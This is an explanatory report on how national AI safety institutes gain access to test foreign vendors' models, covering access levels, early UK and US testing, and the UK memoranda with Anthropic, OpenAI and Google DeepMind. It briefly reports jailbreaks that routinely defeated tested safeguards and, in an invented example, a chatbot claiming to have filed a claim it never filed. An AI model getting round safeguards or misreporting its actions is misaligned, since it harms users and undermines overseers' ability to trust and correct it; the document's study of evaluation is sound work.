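# National AI safety institutes as testers of models supplied by foreign vendors

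## What national safety institutes, sovereign partnerships and testing access are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and an international network of such bodies now has ten members, including the European Union. Over the same period, governments have signed agreements with mostly American AI companies to bring their models into schools, ministries and national infrastructure. A country can therefore have a capable testing body and still have no right to test the model its civil servants use, because a foreign company owns that model and decides who gets access to it, when, and with which protections switched on.

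### What the institutes do, and why they need consent

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that each is a technical office inside government that works only on the safety of advanced AI and has no regulatory powers. Their main work is testing. Staff give a model tasks that show whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, how far it can pursue a goal without human direction, and how easily a user can get round its refusals.

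The institutes differ a good deal in size and ambition. Britain's, which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, is the largest of those for which figures are public. It has over 100 technical staff and advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, Japan's institute planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations and had ruled out doing its own research and development. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The institutes' network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and concentrates on how to test well.

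A test result gives less assurance than a safety certificate. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published before it changed its name, says the science is too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. It claims only that an independent test gives a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

Getting access to the model is the harder part, because the most capable commercial models are mostly closed. The developer keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) on computers it controls, and outsiders can only send questions and read answers. An institute without legal powers has to ask the developer for access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access in practice "remains dependent on developer discretion", even though the British and American institutes have had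 deeper access than most. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

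Araujo and colleagues suspect that government status still helps, since a company that refuses a state body risks stricter rules later. That leverage is strongest over companies the government could regulate, so a mid-sized country has less of it over a developer in California. The European Union is the main exception, because its AI Office does much of what an institute does and also regulates the whole European market. Elsewhere, testing depends on the developer's consent, and the developer's own government may object, as the US government did in September 2026 when it asked that new models be withheld from British testers.

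### Sovereign partnerships and the models they supply

A sovereign partnership is an agreement in which a vendor supplies a government with models, computing capacity or both, and which the parties present as building national AI capability. OpenAI says its programme of this kind, OpenAI for Countries, aimed to sign ten projects with countries or regions in its first phase.

*Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on several linked resources, including computing infrastructure and control over the models themselves. A vendor can supply plenty of infrastructure while keeping control of the models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a trade in "sovereignty-as-a-service", in which companies sell the appearance of independence while customers remain dependent on them. The effects of that dependence became visible in June 2026, when a US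 licensing rule led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for everyone and users in allied countries lost access without warning. The University of Surrey called the episode unprecedented. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that governments negotiate continuity of access with each other, but a treaty that guaranteed continued use could still leave out access for testing.

The model a country receives usually takes one of three forms, and the form largely decides who can test it without asking.

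A ministry or school that uses the vendor's global model gets the same model as every other customer. Once the model is on sale, a safety institute can open an account and test it as a customer would. To test it before release, the institute needs the vendor's agreement.

In a **localised version**, the vendor adjusts its model to a country's language, law or norms through standing instructions, settings or further training. Estonia is the standard example. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, its education version, to the country's secondary schools, and a year later it was piloting a localised version for Estonian students built around the local curriculum. An institute can test a localised version that is open to the public, but it needs the operator to grant access to one that runs only inside a school system or a ministry.

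OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation of products such as ChatGPT to change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and it requires a notice to the user whenever legal requirements have led to an omission. OpenAI names no outside body that checks this. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* shows why a check is needed. It reports that OpenAI was further training its model to fit Emirati dialect and law, and that a person involved told the news site Semafor that one aim was a chatbot that would "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". That aim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule, and only someone with access to the Emirati version could find out which of the two the product follows.

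Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, which a government or domestic company can download and train further to make a national model. Anyone can test the published model without needing permission or working around filters. UK AISI tested two such models in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the country keeps its further-trained copy private, the institute again needs permission to test it, but from a domestic party that its government can instruct or at least pressure.

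### What each kind of access reveals

Testers distinguish pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's release and typically on a development version, from post-release testing, which covers a model already in use. In both cases, what testers can find out depends on how much access to the model the company gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies testing arrangements by access to the model, information about it and time allowed.

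*Customer access to a released model* is the shallowest kind of testing access. It shows how the product treats ordinary users and whether known tricks for defeating its safeguards still work, but it is poor at showing the most harmful things the model could do. When a released model declines to write attack code, the tester cannot easily tell whether it is unable to write the code or has learned to refuse. Limits on the number of queries can also hide what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a task one time in twenty, a tester who gets twenty attempts has about a 36% chance of seeing no success at all, but with a hundred attempts the chance falls below 1%. And because the model has been released, the public is already exposed to any danger the tester finds.

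*Early access before release* may involve the same question-and-answer interface, but the developer can still fix what the tester finds or delay the launch. Time is usually the constraint. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet UK AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI estimates that its lightest tier of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its deepest tier, which uses expert attackers and sometimes human trials, takes several weeks. Charnock and colleagues think a tester with three weeks or less will mostly find the obvious problems. The drawback of a longer window is that the developer may keep changing the model, so the version the institute tested may differ from the one released.

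*Safeguards-off access* lets a tester measure what a model can do, separately from what its safeguards allow. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and run filters (classifiers) that block dangerous questions or answers. A "helpful-only" model lacks the refusal training, and a developer can also switch the filters off for a tester. UK AISI asks for the helpful-only version and the version the public will get, plus the means to train the model further. With both versions, a tester can estimate the most a determined attacker might extract and how much of that the safeguards block. The results are weak evidence about everyday use. eWeek made this point about UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, in which the models had internet access and the vendors' cyber filters were off.

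*Access to the model's history and the people who made it* helps a tester interpret results. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, can show when an ability appeared. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, help a tester distinguish a refusal or weak effort from a real inability. Information about training data suggests where to look for dangerous knowledge. The company's staff can tell a tester which approaches have already failed and whether the tester's results match the company's own. Such access can be minimal, as when OpenAI gave METR, an American testing organisation, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

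Charnock and colleagues class even helpful-only models, checkpoints and reasoning traces as "black-box" access, since the tester sees only what the model produces. "Grey-box" access also includes the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With these, a tester can often estimate how likely a rare behaviour is without running hundreds of attempts. "White-box" access lets the tester see all of the model's internal workings and can reveal abilities that no amount of questioning would bring out.

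Companies have real reasons to limit testers' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the London defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, lists seven security risks of letting testers in, from theft of the model to credentials that stay live after the work ends. Google has an interest in a long list, but Charnock and colleagues, who favour more access, acknowledge most of the same risks. They think tightly controlled interfaces, or testing on the company's premises, could deal with much of the danger.

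### Four questions for any agreement

The same four questions apply to every arrangement between a vendor and a host country, from the UK's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI onwards:

1. Does the agreement name the institute? A promise to work with "the government" on safety may never reach the people who run tests.
2. Does it promise the model, or only information about the model? With information alone, the institute is reading the vendor's account of the vendor's own tests.
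3. Does access come before release? Afterwards, the institute can warn users and the vendor, but it has lost the chance to influence the launch.
4. Is the version tested the version the country uses?

People tend to overlook the fourth. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's joint guidance, tells testers to record the model version, the company serving it and whether safeguards were on, because two providers can serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities". One provider may have compressed the model to save money, or may cut off long documents earlier than the other. Localisation also adds deliberate differences.

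### An invented example

Suppose the housing ministry of a mid-sized country adopts a chatbot that tells tenants which benefits they can claim. Before the vendor released its global model, the national AI safety institute tested it for two weeks, first with safeguards off and then with them on. The institute found that the model could not complete a simulated attack on a company network, gave little help with pathogens beyond what textbooks offer, and refused nearly all harmful requests in English. The vendor then trained a copy further on the national language and housing law and gave it a list of subjects to avoid. The ministry connected this copy to its document store and to a tool that opens claims on tenants' behalf. A local cloud company runs the system.

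The findings about weapons and hacking probably still hold. Training a model on housing law is unlikely to teach it virology, so the institute's estimate of the worst the model can do is still a fair guide, unless someone later gives the chatbot more powerful tools.

The finding about refusals is much less safe to rely on. Further training can make a model less likely to refuse, and UK AISI lists fine-tuning for a specific domain among the changes that may call for a new test. Nobody has tried the harmful requests from the test on this copy or in the national language.

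The institute's test gives no evidence about the failures a tenant is most likely to meet. The chatbot may invent an entitlement, reveal one tenant's details to another, open the wrong claim, or report that it has opened a claim when it has not. These failures come from the documents, tools and filters around the model, none of which existed when the institute tested it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes this argument, using the case of a customer-service bot that makes up a refund policy. The test also misses omissions caused by the chatbot's list of forbidden subjects. If the chatbot never mentions that tenants can take the ministry to court, a test of the global model could not have caught this, because the global model would have mentioned it.

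The ministry's arrangement could get a yes on the first three of the four questions and would still fail the last. Most of the missing work doesn't require confidential information from the vendor. Following the Singapore institute's advice, testers would use the chatbot the way tenants do, in an isolated copy so that no real claims are opened, and ask it real questions from tenants, including the misspellings. They could also put the same questions to the global model and see where the answers differ. For these tests, the institute needs the ministry's cooperation and an account with the vendor. The vendor itself would have to tell the institute what the further training contained and give it advance notice when a new global model will replace the one the chatbot runs on.

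## How voluntary testing began, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023, five months before any AI safety institute existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TNW noted in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. The government also had little capacity to use the access. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who took charge of its new Frontier AI Taskforce that month, later wrote in a UK AISI progress report that the responsible department had one AI researcher at the time.

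A former member of the American institute's staff recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the Biden administration also negotiated voluntary access with company chief executives in 2023, mainly so that officials could test the newest models for national security dangers such as biological and chemical weapons.

### The promise at Bletchley Park

The promise that ministers later relied on came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a general declaration on AI risk. The text on testing came from a smaller session on the second day, attended by ten governments, the European Union and the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Meta and France's Mistral. Matt Clifford, who organised the summit as Sunak's representative, said the government never meant to include China in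 that session, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, and its commitments are soft. The participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their own systems, and that governments have an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen before and after deployment. No company undertakes in the statement to hand over a model, to do so by a certain date, or to hold back a release if a test goes badly.

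Governments accepted the testing role for models "developed within their countries". A government whose citizens only used a model was still responsible for protecting them, and other governments planned to share test results with it where they could do so safely. A country that got its AI from abroad could therefore hope to see the results of others' tests, but it had nothing to cite if it wanted to test the models itself.

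Sunak said the companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology. UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called it non-binding and quoted Sunak's argument that companies should not "mark their own homework".

Clifford clarified this six days after the summit in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. He said nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He considered this a huge step forward, but said it was not a law and that, in theory, the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

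According to his evidence, the government was still negotiating access agreements with the three companies that had made the June promise. He called the agreements very complex because of the commercial secrets and security concerns involved. The government had not asked for model weights. The principle was that testers should get a model in the same form as the public, through a chatbot if the company planned to release one, or in full if it planned to publish the weights. If customers would be able to train the model further, testers should be able to as well. The company would also not use the testers' questions to build later models.

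By itself, that principle gave testers no safeguards-off access, though Clifford did say that the government was not asking for more "at this stage".

Britain accepted a promise instead of passing a law, largely because it was short of time. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the committee in December 2023 that the next models were due within six months, while passing a law took about a year. She expected every country to legislate eventually, but planned no bill for that parliamentary session.

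Clifford had given a different argument for government testing. He said OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor, and he expected commercial pressure to shorten that period next time. This argument fits poorly with a voluntary scheme, because the same pressure would also give a company a reason to shorten the institute's testing time or skip it.

### Five institutes in about a year

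Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, later CAISI) on 1 November 2023, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Britain launched its own institute the day after Harris's announcement by turning Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent body. An official told MPs that the British institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding to the end of the decade.

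Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Singapore had already agreed to work with Britain on testing when the British institute opened, and by October 2024 its own institute was running a pilot exercise on an open-weight model with the British and American institutes. South Korea's institute opened that November. TIME describes the American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes as following Britain's example.

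In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and, according to UK AISI, share model access. The agreement gave Britain a possible second way to access American models, but this also depended on what the companies had agreed to provide.

### The dispute over access in 2024

Within three months of the summit, there was friction between the companies and the institute. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. According to China Daily's account of the report, people close to the companies told the paper that the firms had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of a test. The companies also wanted the institute to work faster.

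The government replied that it would share findings with developers as appropriate and, where it found risks, "would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Without legal powers, it could offer little more than this expectation. Google DeepMind said it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. Hogarth defended the approach by pointing to what the companies had agreed, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*.

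The companies had some reason to worry about speed. Marc Warner, whose firm Faculty AI was a contractor to the institute, warned that trying to test everything could create a backlog for the government. The institute said it could not test every released model and would concentrate on the most advanced.

The House of Commons committee reported on 28 May 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be central to its work. The committee praised the institute's staff but called the lack of access to future models a "major concern", according to Research Professional News. It wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

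Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, presents such refusals as a breach of the summit agreement. That is true if Clifford's account of what the companies agreed is right, but it is hard to say what commitment in the published statement a company would have broken by refusing.

Outsiders could not easily work out who had refused, because the government chose what to publish. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, had told Parliament earlier that month that the institute would release findings where appropriate, taking account of proprietary and national security information (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). That caution is reasonable for a test result that might help someone build a weapon, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the names of companies that had given the institute access.

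The institute became busier, and its access to models may have improved. In November, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that one of the 16 was an OpenAI model and that the institute still had no statutory footing, although the new government had promised legislation. The total may include models already on sale. The first results the institute published, in May 2024, came from publicly available models.

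### The American agreements and the first joint tests

In August 2024, US AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. These terms were clearer than the Bletchley statement because they named the institute, covered the models themselves and included access before release. The announcement did not specify how long the institute would have with a model, or whether it would get the same version as the public.

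The British and American institutes tested two models that autumn and, for the first time, published their results together. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. In both cases the institutes gave their findings to the company before the model's release and published them two to four weeks after it.

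Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and for Claude both also tested the safeguards. In the hacking tests, the model used software tools to work step by step through puzzles, each of which required finding a string of text hidden in a simulated computer system. The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. "Apprentice" puzzles are those that UK AISI's reviewers thought would need one to three years of professional experience.

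| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice hacking puzzles (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

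The comparison models were already on the market, so the table mainly shows how much each new model added to what anyone could already use. The new models added little. Claude was somewhat better at several tasks. OpenAI's o1 was about level with the comparison models or behind them, except that it solved three cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved.

In biology, US AISI found that Claude did worse than human experts on most kinds of research question. With bioinformatics tools, Claude did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and tools also improved o1's results on such questions. UK AISI also worked on biology but published none of its findings for either model.

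NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that, in most cases, publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) defeated the version of the safeguards that US AISI tested. UK AISI, which also used its own jailbreaks, could routinely get past the safeguards it tested. Both institutes noted that researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

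In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their testing time only as "a limited period of access", and they use almost the same words for o1. In that time, staff had to try the tests on practice tasks, fix whatever was limiting the model's performance, run everything and write up the results. They ran the full set twice on o1, because the early version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and some of these problems remained after the first round of fixes. UK AISI said it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

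The scores are also less reliable than they appear. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on apprentice puzzles in UK AISI's autumn test, but 46% in the o1 report, by which time it was on public sale. The o1 test had only 13 apprentice puzzles, so one more success adds almost eight points, and changes to the testing software could also account for some of the difference. The o1 report is inconsistent too, because its summary gives o1 46% on these puzzles, while its results section and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give 36%.

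The institutes wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. They had spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the models might do better with a bigger budget. The institutes also expected users to find techniques they had missed. They had tested development versions of the models, and in the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI said their copy lacked some of the protections planned for the public model. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its own safety report on o1 but left the results out.

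These scores are now out of date. Most of UK AISI's 2024 hacking puzzles were at apprentice level or below, and only two needed an expert. In 2026 the institute warned that Anthropic's Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. Safeguard testing has also gone further, with both institutes testing several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

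The arrangements behind those first tests have outlasted the scores. Each company had negotiated its own terms of access and could withdraw that access. The public did not learn how many days the testers had or what the British biologists found. These arrangements did not come from a sovereign partnership. When the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, its institute was already testing both companies' models before release, so a line about safety testing in either document might add nothing new.

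## The UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025

On 14 February 2025, the British government announced in a single press release that it had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, its first such agreement with an AI developer. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. He and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the memorandum the day before. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new Sovereign AI unit was responsible for the agreement, and the government wanted more with other leading AI companies. OpenAI signed one in July and Google DeepMind in December. In *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) also named the chipmaker Nvidia and the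 AI developer Cohere as signatories.

### A new name and a narrower remit

Kyle's priorities for the renamed institute were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also looked at the manipulation of public opinion and at bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on both. Meyer's account is more convincing on that point, but he was probably wrong to suggest that the institute had also lost interest in AI systems escaping human control. Ten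 days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

Dropping bias from the institute's remit matters for imported models used in public services. If a benefits chatbot gave worse answers to people who write in poor English, the fault would not threaten security, so the government's best-equipped testers would have no brief to look for it. Kyle told Onwurah that his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies, and through work on AI assurance. He did not describe either as a way of testing a vendor's model.

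### What Anthropic and the government signed

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is roughly 500 words long and mostly about adoption. The parties "are collaborating to explore" how AI tools could help people find government information and services online, work that led to an assistant for the GOV.UK website. Only the government makes a commitment on privacy and public trust, which it will "prioritize" as it introduces the tools.

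The institute appears in one clause, under which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Anthropic, through the company's partnership with UK AISI, "will continue their research collaboration" to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose, and will work together to reduce those risks. "Will" is firmer than most of the verbs in the document, but here it refers to something the parties were already doing. They also did not specify what the collaboration consists of, so either testing the next Claude model before its release or writing a joint paper without seeing that model would count.

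In the last section, the parties say they intend to explore further work on science, secure AI supply chains and support for start-ups. Anthropic would also supply data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models, so ministers would learn about AI use in the British economy partly from Anthropic's figures.

The memorandum ends by stating that the arrangement is voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". OpenAI's memorandum repeats this disclaimer word for word. Neither memorandum would therefore change an existing contract between the company and the government, such as one on confidentiality.

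### What OpenAI and the government signed

Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the second memorandum on 21 July 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is broader than Anthropic's. The two sides want to find uses for advanced models across government and the private sector, possibly including justice, defence and security, and education technology. OpenAI may also take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres and other AI infrastructure.

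The memorandum with OpenAI covers UK AISI in its fourth section, "technical information exchange". OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information. It may also include deepening knowledge across government of what models can do, possible joint research on safety, and work on safeguards.

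The information programme is the main new item for the institute, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to set it up. Testers without access to the model would have to trust the information they received.

Neither memorandum contains the word "testing". A year earlier, the American institute had obtained clearer terms from the same two companies, which gave it access to major new models before and after release, so neither company objected in principle to a public promise of that kind. The British government may not have asked for one, since its institute already had access by another route.

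### The later agreement with Google DeepMind

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the third memorandum, which the government published on 11 December 2025. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is an agreement with Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

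The Google DeepMind memorandum has firmer terms on access. The company will deepen its work with the institute by "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models", meaning its most advanced ones. The parties also plan to exchange information on signs that AI progress is speeding up, on economic effects and on new security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months, while those with Anthropic and OpenAI have no stated term.

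How much firmer this commitment is depends on the meaning of "priority", which the parties do not define. It could mean access before the public, or only access ahead of other outside researchers. The same company had offered "early or priority access" in June 2023, and the wording was no more exact two and a half years later. The parties set no minimum testing time and do not mention versions with the safeguards off. This memorandum, too, is voluntary and not legally binding.

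| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the institute? | Yes | Yes, in a list of possible work | Yes |
| Does it promise the model or only information? | Neither; existing research continues | Information only, and only as a possibility | Both |
| Does access come before release? | Not stated | Not stated | "Priority" access, undefined |
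| Is the version tested the version the country uses? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The last row matters most for Google DeepMind, because its memorandum provides for a local version. The company will try to develop a version of Gemini around England's national curriculum that "meets government expectations for safety in education". UK AISI gets access to the frontier models, but the parties give it no role in checking whether the curriculum version meets those expectations.

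Google DeepMind and UK AISI also announced a separate research memorandum that day. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, describe it as broadening the relationship from testing to more basic research on how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how chatbots affect people's wellbeing, and how AI might change the economy. They write that the company will share "proprietary models, data and ideas". UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists "shared access to data and ideas" but does not mention models, which may be careless drafting. Isaac told Fortune that the research concerned upcoming questions more than present models, so the memorandum probably adds little to the institute's ability to test the next Gemini.

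### How ministers, companies and critics described the deals

Ministers described the OpenAI deal in stronger terms than those of the memorandum they had signed. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* states that the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with UK AISI, whereas the memorandum states only that it may. Kyle added that the partnership would give Britain "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward", although the government gained no say over what OpenAI releases or when. OpenAI (2025) more accurately listed the work with UK AISI among its "non-binding commitments to explore".

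Anthropic announced that it would keep working with UK AISI "to research and evaluate" what AI can do. This went slightly beyond the memorandum, which does not include evaluation, although the institute had tested one of Anthropic's models before release the previous autumn.

The OpenAI deal got worse press. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the plans "nebulous and non-committal" and pointed out that the government had not committed itself either and could still accept a better offer from Anthropic. Onwurah found the agreement "very thin on detail" and wanted guarantees about data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. Narayan (2025) responded to such concerns that September in *OpenAI*, another written answer, stressing that the memorandum gave OpenAI no access to public data and committed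 no public money.

Unlike critics who wanted more testing, Kirkwood (2025) argued in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* that OpenAI's promise to inform the government about model risks was a distraction. She thought it would keep officials on "bogus debates about existential risk" and away from harms such as faulty automated decisions. Her complaint fits the institute's narrower remit, because the institute no longer looks for most of the faults that worry her.

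The deal's public uses were also slow to appear. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*, reported that DSIT said it had trialled no AI projects under the OpenAI memorandum, in reply to a freedom of information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy. The same month, a member of Parliament asked whether the three developers had agreed any "specific, measurable deliverables". Narayan named none in his reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, but pointed to Anthropic's work on GOV.UK and a collaboration between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice. Both replies can be true, because the Ministry of Justice's work need not be a DSIT trial.

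### Where the testing access comes from

UK AISI was testing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before any of the companies signed a memorandum. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and Isaac and Larter date Google DeepMind's testing partnership to November 2023. Kahn (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* that this testing runs under voluntary agreements. The government has not published these agreements.

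The terms on which UK AISI tests the two companies' models are evidently more generous than those of the memoranda. The institute says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it the "in-depth model access" it needed to work on their safeguards, including private tools and details of how the safeguards work. Someone who read only the memoranda would conclude that it had hardly any access to the companies' models. Its test reports show that it had a good deal, but not whether the companies had promised this access, for how long, or on what conditions they could end it.

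Such arrangements also do not require a sovereign partnership. UK AISI has since announced a direct partnership with Microsoft on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, though *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* gives no terms for access to Microsoft's models.

In January 2026 a Member of Parliament took it as known that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament). Narayan gave the same reply in March to a question about xAI's model (Narayan 2026, *Grok*).

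He has not been consistent about it. Two weeks after the answer on Grok, in the reply about deliverables, he volunteered that before releasing their models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of problems that the institute had helped to find. By July he was naming Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that supplied recent models before release.

That left xAI and Meta. Perhaps the institute has tested their models and ministers prefer not to say so, or perhaps the companies refused. Narayan's standard reply is consistent with both possibilities, so a company that refuses faces no public consequences. The Commons committee had wanted ministers to impose such consequences when it asked in May 2024 for the names of developers that had refused.

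### One department as customer, host and tester

The memoranda also raised a conflict of interest. In July 2025 DSIT wanted OpenAI to invest in British data centres and was looking for places to use its models across government. UK AISI, which was supposed to find problems with those models, was part of the same department. Kyle, the minister responsible for the institute, signed the partnership.

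The conflict would be unlikely to produce a false score, but it could more easily influence judgement calls, such as which models get the deepest tests, whether an awkward result is published in the week of a ministerial announcement, and how hard officials press a company that offers only a few days of access. Outsiders can see almost none of these decisions. Kirkwood argues more broadly that a company whose technology runs through critical public infrastructure becomes harder to regulate at all.

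When Google DeepMind signed its research memorandum, Kahn asked William Isaac whether UK AISI could stay objective about a company that was now its research partner. Isaac did not answer directly. He said that the research agreement created "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction", that no money would change hands, and that the researchers would publish their work for anyone to review. Publication is a reasonable check on the joint research but not on the institute's tests, because ministers and the institute decide which test results to release.

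The government's written protection deals with purchasing. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda each end with the awkwardly worded sentence "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that signing does not settle who wins later contracts. The Google DeepMind memorandum is much more detailed. It states that participation will neither help nor harm the company in any competition, and that the parties do not intend any activity that could create "an organisational conflict of interest" in future procurements.

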